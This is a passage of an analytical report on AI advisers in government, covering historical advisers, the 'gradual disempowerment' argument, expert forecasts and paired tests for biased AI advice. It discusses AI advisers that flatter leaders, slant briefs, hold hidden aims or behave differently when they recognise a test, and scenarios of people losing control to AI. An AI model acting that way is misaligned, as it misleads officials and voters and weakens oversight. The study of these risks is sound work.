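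Svolik also describes leaders who became too powerful for their allies to threaten, such as Stalin. Stalin was still in power when he died of a stroke in 1953. The purges helped protect him from a coup, but officials like Golikov also learned from them what could happen to people who displeased him. A leader can therefore become harder to displace and easier to mislead at the same time.

### Do advisers change leaders' choices?

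The best quantitative evidence on advice comes from the United States during the Cold War. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to estimate how hawkish (inclined to use force) 1,134 foreign policy decision-makers were, and examined 2,685 deliberations between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents more often chose conflict when hawks dominated the debate, even after accounting for the president's own views.

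An adviser who honestly believes in force will notice different facts and recommend different options from one who doesn't, and enough such advisers can change the decision without deceiving anyone. An AI adviser with a consistent tilt might affect the balance in the same way as an extra hawk if it contributed to every meeting. But the study is observational, so it cannot prove that the advice caused the decision. A president who was already considering force may have listened to more hawks for that reason.

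In a talk, *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Schub reported that hawkish messages tend to win because others, especially conservative leaders, defer to them. Schub also reported that advisers with more experience or better social connections did not have extra influence. If this holds more widely, a newcomer with the right message could be as influential as a trusted veteran, which would make it easier for an AI system to gain influence quickly.

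Leaders depend on advisers for information, but they also design the process that limits advisers' influence, as *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Jost, 2025) adds that officials' influence depends on how centralised decisions are and how leaders choose those officials. Wilhelm and Childeric both faced a dominant adviser, but only Wilhelm could still replace him.

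### What the famous cases leave out

Historians write much more about advisers who took a throne and spies who fooled an army than about loyal advisers or planted reports that a clerk threw away. Suppose that 1,000 people try to mislead a ruler and 50 succeed. If history books include all 50 successes but only 10 of the failures, a reader will conclude that 83 per cent of attempts succeed, when the true figure is 5 per cent.

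But some successes are also missing, because nobody discovered them. People know about Garbo because Britain won the war and a retired official, J. C. Masterman, published an account of the system in 1972. They know how many tainted reports the CIA sent because investigators were already looking into Ames. A deception that left no defector and no open archive would not appear in any list. Deceptions in general therefore probably take longer to discover than those in the table, and nobody knows whether the famous cases make success look more or less common than it is.

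The judgments about outcomes are also uncertain. Historians can name other reasons for the invasion of Iraq, but they can't know whether it would have happened without Curveball's claims.

### How AI advisers differ from human ones

Rulers can wait for a human adviser to retire or die. The mayors of the palace became more dangerous when one family held the office for generations, because a mayor's death no longer ended his family's control. An AI product could similarly stay in a ministry through several elections, while the staff who remember working without it leave. But developers often replace their models within a year, and a new model may not share the old one's bias.

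Human advisers also have rivals, and this is one of the oldest protections a ruler has. Bismarck's opponents, for example, gave Wilhelm a reason to doubt him. The protection is weaker if the rivals all consult the same AI model. Guillaume worked in only one chancellor's office, but a flaw in a shared model could affect the advice of every rival at once.

An AI adviser may have no ambition to take power, which would remove the main danger that Han Fei and Machiavelli had in mind. But Machiavelli's test, watching whether a minister was getting rich, would be less useful, because a sycophantic model gains nothing that anyone could notice. His remedy of honours and money would not help either. If the system did have an aim of its own, the official would have to detect it without the clues people normally use to judge one another.

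A more hopeful difference is that a chatbot can contradict a head of government without danger to itself, whereas Golikov had good reason to think that honesty could get him killed. The chatbot may still agree out of sycophancy.

An AI adviser is also much easier to remove than a mayor of the palace with his own soldiers, at least while a ministry can still do the work without it. A minister may only need to cancel a contract, whereas Wilhelm II needed the army's loyalty and the nerve to dismiss a statesman as famous as Bismarck.

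The largest advantage of an AI adviser is that a ministry can experiment on it. In an afternoon, a ministry can have a model assess the same evidence a thousand times, telling it in half the trials that the leader expects war and in the other half that he doesn't, and compare the answers. Nobody could have tested in this way whether Golikov's assessments depended on what he thought Stalin expected. A ministry can also keep every question and reply, whereas historians have to reconstruct most conversations between rulers and advisers from memoirs. The comparison would fail if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, or if the developer changed it soon afterwards.

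## Could reliance on AI advisers gradually take power from those who govern?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over their own governments by depending on AI systems, even if those systems never try to seize power. The Frankish kings had similarly come to depend on the mayors of the palace, who needed little deception to replace them.

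Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens, however imperfectly, partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff their offices and serve in their armies. People whom a state needs can strike, protest or refuse an order. The paper points to "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income and can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend less on their taxes. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth and did most of its official work, any state could end up in that position. Citizens would still vote, but their government would have fewer other reasons to listen to them.

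Advice is a small part of this argument. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that politicians may increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, while formally remaining in charge. That could happen without mass unemployment or an automated army, so it is worth examining separately. Applied to advisers alone, the argument has four steps, and it fails if any step fails.

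### From useful advice to lost control

First, politicians find that they can't compete without AI advice. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, describes politicians who use AI advisers to win elections and keep voters happy, which encourages their rivals to do the same. In the grain example, the finance minister might come to a meeting with forty versions of the export restriction, all with cost estimates, while the trade minister, whose staff worked by hand, has two. If the trade minister loses the argument, she will probably use the system next time.

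This step assumes that better analysis wins political contests, which is often untrue. Ministers also win because their party is loyal or they give a good speech. It also assumes that nobody limits the race. A cabinet could agree to keep AI estimates out of budget meetings, but rival states would find a similar agreement much harder, since each would suspect the others of cheating.

Next, human expertise and rival sources of advice decline. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in a skill as soon as they think AI will take it over. For example, an experienced trade official retires and the ministry spends her salary on software, while students who see no jobs in agricultural economics study something else. If the farmers' union and the banks also buy forecasts based on the same model, the minister has no independent source of advice left.

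The farmers' union has good reason to prevent this, because it wants figures it can use against the ministry. The ministry could also keep a small team that estimates some costs by hand, though anyone looking for savings would notice that the team duplicates the software's work. There is little evidence on how fast such expertise would disappear. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a world around 2049 in which human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. These figures follow from the equations Sahoo chose, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it.

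In the third step, decisions follow the advice even where it departs from the interests of the leader or the public. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compares AI systems to officials in imperial China who controlled which papers reached the emperor. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to put some reports first and delay others, which let them influence which problems the emperor treated as urgent. They did not always need to falsify anything. Niu argues that AI systems that find, rank and summarise documents could end up in the same position, because approving a polished draft takes less effort than going back to the evidence.

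An official who overrides the system also takes a personal risk. If bread runs short after the minister rejects its advice, she will have to explain why she rejected it, whereas if she had followed it, she could blame the system. Habit may also matter. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) uses a mathematical model of a single user to show that an AI that can only talk may still gain control if its messages make the user more likely to follow later ones.

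But a minister does not lose power just by following advice often, since she still gets what she wants if the advice serves her aims. The third step requires a lasting gap between what the system recommends and what she or the public would want if they understood the choice. 80,000 Hours suggests that such a gap could come from measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people. For example, a system that the ministry judges by next month's bread price may keep recommending export restrictions, because they lower the price at once, while farmers take years to give up growing grain. The gap would narrow if the measure included the later costs, or if the minister still knew enough to ask about them.

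Finally, going back becomes too difficult. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that each decision to delegate can be reasonable while together they weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions. It adds that dependence becomes a permanent loss of control only if no realistic way to restore control remains. Suppose rebuilding the ministry's team of grain analysts would take five years, and a minister usually serves for two. Each minister would pay for a team that only a successor could use, so each might leave the rebuilding to the next.

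A public failure could change that, because governments often find money after a disaster that they couldn't find before, so whether failures become public matters. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures in those with more capable and more digital administrations, after allowing for growth in AI. Capable governments may deal with failures internally, so that voters never hear about them, or they may have fewer failures. Niu presents the analysis only as a test of plausibility, and the analysis gives little reason to prefer the first, more worrying explanation.

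### How small tilts add up

Suppose the trade ministry makes 100 decisions a year. In 90 of them, the right choice is clear whatever the brief recommends. The other 10 are close enough that the brief's recommendation can decide them, and all 10 are about whether to keep work with the ministry's own staff or give it to the company that supplies its AI system.

The staff and the supplier will each get their way in about five of the ten decisions if the briefs are honest but imperfect, because the errors will favour each side about equally often. The supplier will get its way in all ten if every brief is slightly biased in its favour.

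| Period | Close decisions | Supplier wins with random errors | Supplier wins with a constant tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | About 5, give or take 1.6 | 10 |
| 4 years | 40 | About 20, give or take 3.2 | 40 |
| 10 years | 100 | About 50, give or take 5 | 100 |

The "give or take" figures are one standard deviation, which for even odds is half the square root of the number of decisions. Random errors therefore only partly cancel. The typical imbalance grows from 1.6 decisions to 5 over ten years, but the number of extra decisions that the tilt gives the supplier grows from 5 to 50. Random errors can still do a lot of harm, since a wrong decision about grain hurts somebody whichever way it goes, but they don't keep moving power towards the same party.

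The table treats the number of close decisions as fixed, but each task handed to the supplier leaves fewer staff who can argue against handing over the next, so some decisions that used to be clear may become close. If the number of close decisions grew by 10 per cent a year, the supplier would win about 159 in ten years instead of 100. The number could also fall if the remaining staff noticed what was happening and became harder to convince.

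The weakest part of the illustration is the assumption that every tilt points the same way. That would require a common cause, such as training data that makes AI systems look more reliable than they are, or a measure of success that counts savings and ignores lost expertise. Sycophancy alone would not be enough, because a sycophantic system would tell a minister who distrusted the supplier to keep the work in the ministry.

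All of this could happen without an attacker or a deceptive AI. Kulveit and colleagues stress that people and institutions could produce the whole process by following their own incentives. A manipulator could make the tilts favour the same direction, which they might not otherwise do, and could also choose which decisions to influence. Someone at the supplier might leave 95 of the 100 decisions alone and tilt only the briefs on renewing the supplier's contract, funding the audit unit and replacing retired analysts. A few decisions of that kind could make reliance on the AI hard to reverse much sooner than dozens of ordinary ones would. Even if investigators caught the manipulator, the government would still lack the analysts it had not replaced.

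### Who would lose power, and to whom?

A leader, an electorate and humanity as a whole could each lose power through AI advice, but one can lose while another gains.

If the supplier's managers control how the minister's briefs are slanted, power passes from her to them. This is serious in a democracy because nobody elected the managers and voters can't remove them, but humans still decide what happens. A later government could end the contract, provided it could still do the work itself or find another supplier.

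Voters can lose power even as their leader gains it. Officials who disagree with a president can slow down an order, leak it or refuse to carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if a government controls them successfully, don't build their own power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, which makes them attractive to governments that value control. A president whose AI advisers served him perfectly could do without many of the people who now restrain him.

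Humanity as a whole loses power only if no group of people, including the supplier's managers, can change direction. That could happen if the managers also depended on AI advice that they couldn't evaluate, and if competition ruined any company or state that tried to stop using it. Kulveit and colleagues think such a loss could be permanent and might even lead to human extinction. Dependence on advisers would contribute to it, but their argument also relies on wider claims about AI replacing human labour and influencing culture. If ministers were found to defer to chatbots, that would therefore be much better evidence of the first two losses than of this one.

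### Would good advisers protect the people they advise?

The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, on the forum LessWrong, accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence but questions why leaders would. According to the post, dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. If developers learn to build AI that is truthful and does what its users want, these leaders could ask it whether a policy would make them lose control. They would have a strong interest in the answer and be few enough to make a deal with one another. The post also argues that handing decisions to such a system could increase people's effective control. A minister who now relies on a two-page brief would arguably have more power with an adviser that had read every document and honestly warned her what she would regret.

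Jan Kulveit replied that the outcome depends on whom the AI serves. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, its leaders may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. The post's author asked him why leaders wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals.

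Another commenter conceded that truthful advisers might be enough to prevent such failures, but asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers today. Some leaders may also understand the warning and carry on anyway. One commenter imagined a person who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards.

The objection is strong where the leader is the one who might lose power, because a truthful adviser blocks the third step for the person who uses it. A truthful adviser protects the electorate much less, since a president who is told that a policy will weaken parliament may welcome that. The post treats a concentration of power among a few people as a real risk, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether those few would also lose control.

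The post also predicts that people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have capable AI to help them solve it. This is a reasonable argument for waiting if the early stages are visible and reversible. It is much weaker if the ministry has stopped hiring the analysts who would notice the problem.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. The criticism has some merit. A state that followed bad advice on grain for ten years might face riots, bankruptcy or power cuts, any of which could interrupt its use of AI. This would be a terrible way to regain control, but the possibility makes the smooth decline in these scenarios less likely.

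### What happened to kings and aristocrats

In the same discussion, Kulveit used the British monarchy to show that a ruler can keep formal power while losing real power. In the thirteenth century, the king had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money they raised. The organisation that collects them today is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say over the duties or how the money is spent.

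One commenter objected that kings did not lose power subtly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was deposed, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up power peacefully, but they knew what had happened to the others. Another commenter argued that medieval kings had been useful because they settled disputes between powerful lords, and that this justification disappeared as kings gathered more power. Economic change is another explanation, since a king who needs money from merchants has to bargain with them.

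None of these explanations has much to do with advice. The monarchy shows that an office can outlive its power, which supports the broad argument of Kulveit and colleagues, but it is poor evidence for the four steps. The closest thing to advice in the discussion is one commenter's point that kings and aristocrats read writers such as Voltaire, and some sincerely came to believe in giving up part of their power. If those writers were right, this was the best kind of persuasion.

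Another objection is that losing power may not be so bad. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong initial position. Yet many of the aristocrats' descendants have lived longer and more comfortably than their ancestors. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, where people keep their wealth or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs.

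One reply is that the entrepreneurs who replaced the aristocrats were also human. They wanted food, houses and medicine, so the economy kept producing things that aristocrats could buy. An economy that mainly served AI systems might use its land and energy for other things. But that reply concerns humanity as a whole. A minister who merely loses influence to a supplier will probably still live comfortably. It is harder to say whether she is entitled to accept that loss, since she holds her power on behalf of voters who may not agree.

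### Signs of people ceding their judgement

The best data on whether people are already handing their judgement to AI come from a study of ordinary users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, or make value judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values. A transcript rarely reveals all this, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that it had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

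| Type of distortion | What creates the potential | A severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI could give the user false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
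| Action | The user leaves decisions that involve values to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 per cent of those about society and culture, and under 1 per cent of those about software development. The AI seldom gave unprompted advice. Users typically asked it what to do or whether they were right, and few disputed the answer.

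Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average, as well as those in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, and these users often showed signs of regret. This fits the worry that people notice they have ceded too much control only after something goes wrong.

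In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. People may have grown more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have started rating conversations.

The rates are rough, because another Claude model classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one severity level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who regretted the advice later and never told the chatbot. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic and the other two co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, so their interests may have biased the work in opposite directions, if at all.

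The study can't show how often officials give up their judgement. It covered consumer accounts, didn't identify officials among the users, and didn't include the separate tools that governments buy. Its definitions fit a person in a personal crisis better than an office processing documents. A staff member who asked for a summary and received the false figure of 4 billion would show no distress or submission, and a classifier without access to the true cost could easily rate the conversation as harmless. Sharma and colleagues also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering if the person can still understand the world and act on their values without it, so their figures can't show whether a ministry is losing its own analysts, which is the second step of the argument.

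## What do forecasts say about losing control through AI advisers?

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how likely leaders are to lose control by relying on AI advice, or of how likely someone is to manipulate a head of government's AI adviser. Forecasters have answered related questions about AI systems that restrict people's rights, democracies that become authoritarian and AI that operates outside human control. Leaders could lose power to their AI advisers without any of these happening, so the answers are only indirect evidence.

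Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* is less relevant to AI advisers than its title suggests. Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events, and in January 2025 its 16 forecasters on this question gave a probability of 7.9 per cent. A question with the same title on Manifold, a prediction market that mainly uses play money, stood at 34 per cent. The question would resolve as yes if, for example, AI systems kept at least 1 per cent of a country's people out of their savings for a year, or stopped at least 5 per cent of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election. A cabinet that approved every AI recommendation would meet neither condition, but a faulty fraud filter at a few large banks could meet the first. One commenter objected that most people would expect the title to mean an AI taking over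 a national government, perhaps through manipulation or blackmail.

### How 272 experts rated the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent set of expert ratings in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert was given a list of 24 risks and rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

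These answers produce a severity score and a probability of catastrophe, which are easy to confuse. Suppose one expert puts 50 points on level 2 and 50 on level 4, while another puts 50 on level 1 and 50 on level 5. Both give a mean severity of 3, but the first puts the probability of catastrophe (level 5) at zero and the second puts it at 50 per cent. A mean severity of 3.5 out of 5 therefore does not imply a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe.

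The list had no category for manipulated advice to officials, but it included manipulation under "dangerous capabilities", fraud and disinformation. Dangerous capabilities tied for the highest severity, at 3.49, and the experts gave the category a 21.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. It also covers weapons development and hacking, so the share of the risk that comes from manipulation is unknown. False or misleading information scored 3.44 for severity, and the experts gave it a 12.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

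In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity, but eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Loss of human agency, which the paper says includes delegating key decisions to AI, was not in the top five for severity. The experts still gave it, like the other risks, at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

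The scale may suit a cyberattack better than a slow loss of influence. It defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find security harms easier to picture than gradual social change, which could have lowered the ratings for overreliance and loss of agency. But experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts. Only 12 of the 227 respondents who named their type of employer worked for a government, so probably few of them had seen how a minister uses a brief.

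### What national security officials expect

A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reached people much closer to such decisions. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the responses of 111 national security practitioners questioned between April and July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent had worked for the US government. When asked for the top three threats from advanced AI, 39 per cent chose the threat of people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. More chose misuse by adversaries (72 per cent) or automated disinformation (51 per cent).

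They also ranked the threats from AI-driven information operations. Influence campaigns that adapt faster than anyone can respond came first, and the other top concerns included AI-generated intelligence products that influence strategic decisions during a crisis. The threat from these products is close to that of a manipulated brief, but a ranking doesn't show how likely the respondents thought it was.

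Survey respondents gave a median estimate of 33 per cent for the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. The spread may partly reflect different readings of the question, because "outside human control" could describe either a rogue hacking agent or a government that can no longer manage without its AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

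### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Its most relevant result concerns how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes only two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster expect roughly the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert sees about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight will also have become authoritarian.

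Forecasters who expected more authoritarian states were mostly thinking of surveillance, censorship and repression. AI advisers could also contribute to authoritarianism, for instance by letting a president do without officials who might resist him. But if the grain minister lost influence to her AI supplier, her country's score on the Democracy Index could stay the same.

The 25 per cent is also conditional on AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. If that had a 20 per cent chance (an invented figure), this route would add 5 percentage points to the overall risk. The panel has estimated how likely rapid progress is, but a critic commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* argues that the panel's answers may not be probabilities. The question asks what share of panellists will choose each scenario in 2030. A panellist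 who is sure that 30 per cent will choose "rapid" would answer 30, even if they thought "rapid" had no chance of being the most popular answer.

The panel's other forecasts are a reason for caution about the Delphi figures. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15 per cent by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance of harm from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, although their threshold was a million deaths rather than 50. They also counted political harms, which may explain part of the gap. Superforecasters are often less worried than experts about extreme outcomes, but they gave the 2050 event a higher chance than the panel's experts did, at 70 per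 cent.

Forecasts of the worst outcomes differ far more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people worked together to find out why they disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. He also expected politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT, but gave no probability for that. He thought it might make them represent voters better in the short run.

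### Does a good record on AI progress help with politics?

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. As Hadshar describes, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Both groups thought an AI was unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, though the experts thought it slightly more likely. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In 2026 the Institute reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert still substantially underestimates AI progress.

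Better models make rapid progress more likely, which should raise any forecast that depends on it. But forecasters who underestimated the models' abilities could still overestimate AI's influence on government, because a ministry can take years to adopt a tool that already works.

Political forecasts are also harder to make and to check. Benchmark scores mostly rise, so extending a trend is a reasonable start, but political trends often reverse. For example, Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) surveyed 568 political scientists in July 2026, who thought American democracy had partly recovered from its low points in Trump's second term. People react to warnings, too. Some, but not all, members of the Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules before AI could cause a global catastrophe.

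Forecasts about a government's public acts can be hard to score, and a forecast about whether a president really makes his own decisions would be far harder. The panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

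### Multiplying four steps

Without a direct forecast, one can at least estimate the parts. The four steps from useful advice to lost control have a combined probability of

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

where each term after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. History can't supply these numbers, because nobody knows how many misleading advisers failed or escaped notice. Every number in the rest of this calculation is invented.

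If one person gives each step of a four-step argument a probability of 0.2 and another gives each step 0.6, their overall probabilities are 0.0016 (about 1 in 600) and about 0.13 (1 in 8). The second is about 80 times higher, although neither person's estimate is extreme at any single step. The gap between the concerned group (20 per cent) and the sceptics (0.12 per cent) could arise in the same way if they were judging a four-step argument and differed by a factor of about 3.6 at each step.

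Doubling the probability of any step doubles the result, so new evidence matters most for the step with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible probabilities. The total from the next set of numbers is 2.4 per cent.

| Step | Best guess | Plausible range | Total if only this step varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders need AI advice | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 2.1% to 2.7% |
| Human expertise declines | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.4% to 3.4% |
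| Decisions follow the advice against the leader's or public's interests | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.6% to 6% |
| Going back becomes too difficult | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.6 | 1.2% to 4.8% |

The first range is narrow because many officials already use AI, and the third is wide because no published experiment seems to have given manipulated AI advice to sitting ministers. With these numbers, proof that every leader needs AI advice would raise the total only from 2.4 to 3 per cent, while good evidence on whether officials follow bad advice could change it tenfold.

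The steps also share causes, so it is wrong to estimate each one separately and multiply. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 60 per cent chance if it is fast and a 20 per cent chance if it is slow. A forecaster asked about any one step alone would answer 40 per cent, and multiplying four of those gives 2.6 per cent. But the chance of all four steps is 13 per cent if progress is fast and 0.16 per cent if it is slow, which averages to about 6.6 per cent. The correct total is higher because the first step happening is evidence that progress is fast, which raises the chance of the second from 40 to 50 per cent.

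Links between steps can also lower the total. If bad advice caused a bread shortage, the ministry might rehire its analysts, which would make going back easier. The calculation covers only this route, so a low total would not show that an AI-assisted coup is unlikely.

### Questions that could be settled by 2031

Forecasters could make more progress on narrower questions whose answers will appear in a public source. The following four would test the less certain parts of the argument.

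| Question | What it tests | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will economists' share of the UK civil service be at least 20 per cent lower in March 2030 than in March 2026? | Decline of human expertise | The Cabinet Office's annual Civil Service Statistics | 31 December 2030 |
| In an experiment with at least 200 serving officials or legislators, will slanted AI advice change the share choosing an option by 10 percentage points or more, compared with accurate advice? | Whether decisions follow bad advice | First such study in a peer-reviewed journal, with its methods registered in advance | 31 December 2029 |
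| Will a court, parliamentary committee or inspector general in a G7 country find that someone deliberately altered AI advice used by a minister or head of government? | Whether manipulation happens | The published finding | 31 December 2030 |
| Will the UK's National Audit Office or the US Government Accountability Office report that a department kept an AI supplier because its own staff could no longer do the work? | Difficulty of going back | The auditors' published reports | 30 June 2031 |

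The first question uses a share so that general job cuts don't count as a fall, though the share could still fall for reasons other than AI. If nobody runs the experiment, the second question should be cancelled rather than answered "no". A "no" to the third or fourth would be weak evidence, since investigators may not have looked.

A regularly updated index could show gradual change better than a few yes-or-no questions. In his interview, Duvenaud mentioned a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people are losing over time. No edition, list of measures or launch date seems to be public. A website called *Tracking AI Influence* already collects measures of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, but nothing shows that it is the planned index. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, a pilot index, scores countries by how vulnerable they are to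 AI-assisted moves towards authoritarianism, not by how much control people have already lost.

An index that covered AI advisers would need data that governments rarely publish, such as how often ministers overrule an AI recommendation. Even that figure would be ambiguous, because ministers might rarely overrule an AI because its advice is good, not because they have lost power.

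## How can distorted advice be detected?

Counting how often a minister overrules an AI adviser can't show whether its advice is distorted, so somebody has to test the advice itself.

Checking every statement in the grain brief would not reveal the distortion, because its five low estimates of cost are all genuine. The brief is misleading because it leaves out fifteen other estimates, and a checker who reads only the brief has nothing to compare it with. AlgorithmWatch complains that official guidance directs staff to review AI output but doesn't explain how to notice an answer that is accurate but skewed.

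A checker with the full list could do better by calculating how likely the selection would be by chance. Five estimates drawn at random from twenty would be the five lowest once in 15,504 draws on average, and all five would be among the ten lowest less than 2 per cent of the time. A search engine doesn't draw at random, and there may be an innocent explanation, perhaps because the low estimates are the newest, but such an unlikely selection is a good reason to ask how the estimates were chosen.

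Some distortions are visible only across many documents. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments that GPT-5 mini wrote on 558 proposed US regulations with comments that people had submitted. About 30 per cent of the points people made opposed the proposal, compared with 5 per cent of the model's. Most of the model's points asked for changes. People appealed to values such as fairness or public health in 27 per cent of their points, and the model did so in 4.5 per cent. Each of the model's comments could be reasonable by itself, but an official who used the model to predict the public's reaction would expect mostly requests for changes and might be unprepared for the amount of opposition.

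### Changing one detail and keeping the evidence fixed

In a paired test, a tester asks an AI system two versions of a question that differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer, then compares the answers. Models can answer identical questions differently, so each version needs many runs.

In AlgorithmWatch's test on AI regulation, the model's reply to the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, described strong regulation as better supported, while its reply to the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, described caution as better supported. Both offices' emails were in a single prompt, written as if by a policy analyst preparing a parliamentary hearing, so the model contradicted itself even though it had access to both.

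The prompt also included an instruction to be "maximally helpful to this recipient", which encourages tailoring. The two offices also stated opposite worries, so a cleaner test would send each email separately and swap only the names.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes the method used in the nuclear-energy test. Michele Loi, who co-wrote AlgorithmWatch's article, used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI model questions another and a judge model scores the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same short argument for nuclear power seven times. It gave the argument 0.72 when no source was named, 0.58 when the anti-nuclear Swiss Energy Foundation was named as the source, and 0.78 when the source was KOF, an economic institute in Zurich.

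These were successive answers in one conversation, and the 0.78 came last, so the model's earlier scores may have affected it. Loi wrongly stated in an earlier version of his paper that each source was rated in a new conversation. In eight of his 26 runs, the rating did not change. Loi had suggested that this happened because the model noticed the test, but he has withdrawn that claim because the logs don't show the reason. AlgorithmWatch calls its tests small and says that the pattern was not universal.

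Loi's much stricter follow-up collected 2,976 ratings, each in a separate request. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument 0.36 when it came from the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.64 from College Republicans. A civil-rights argument got nearly the same rating from either source (0.74 and 0.72), so the model did not simply rate everything from CODEPINK lower. GPT-4o showed little effect of this kind on any pair tested.

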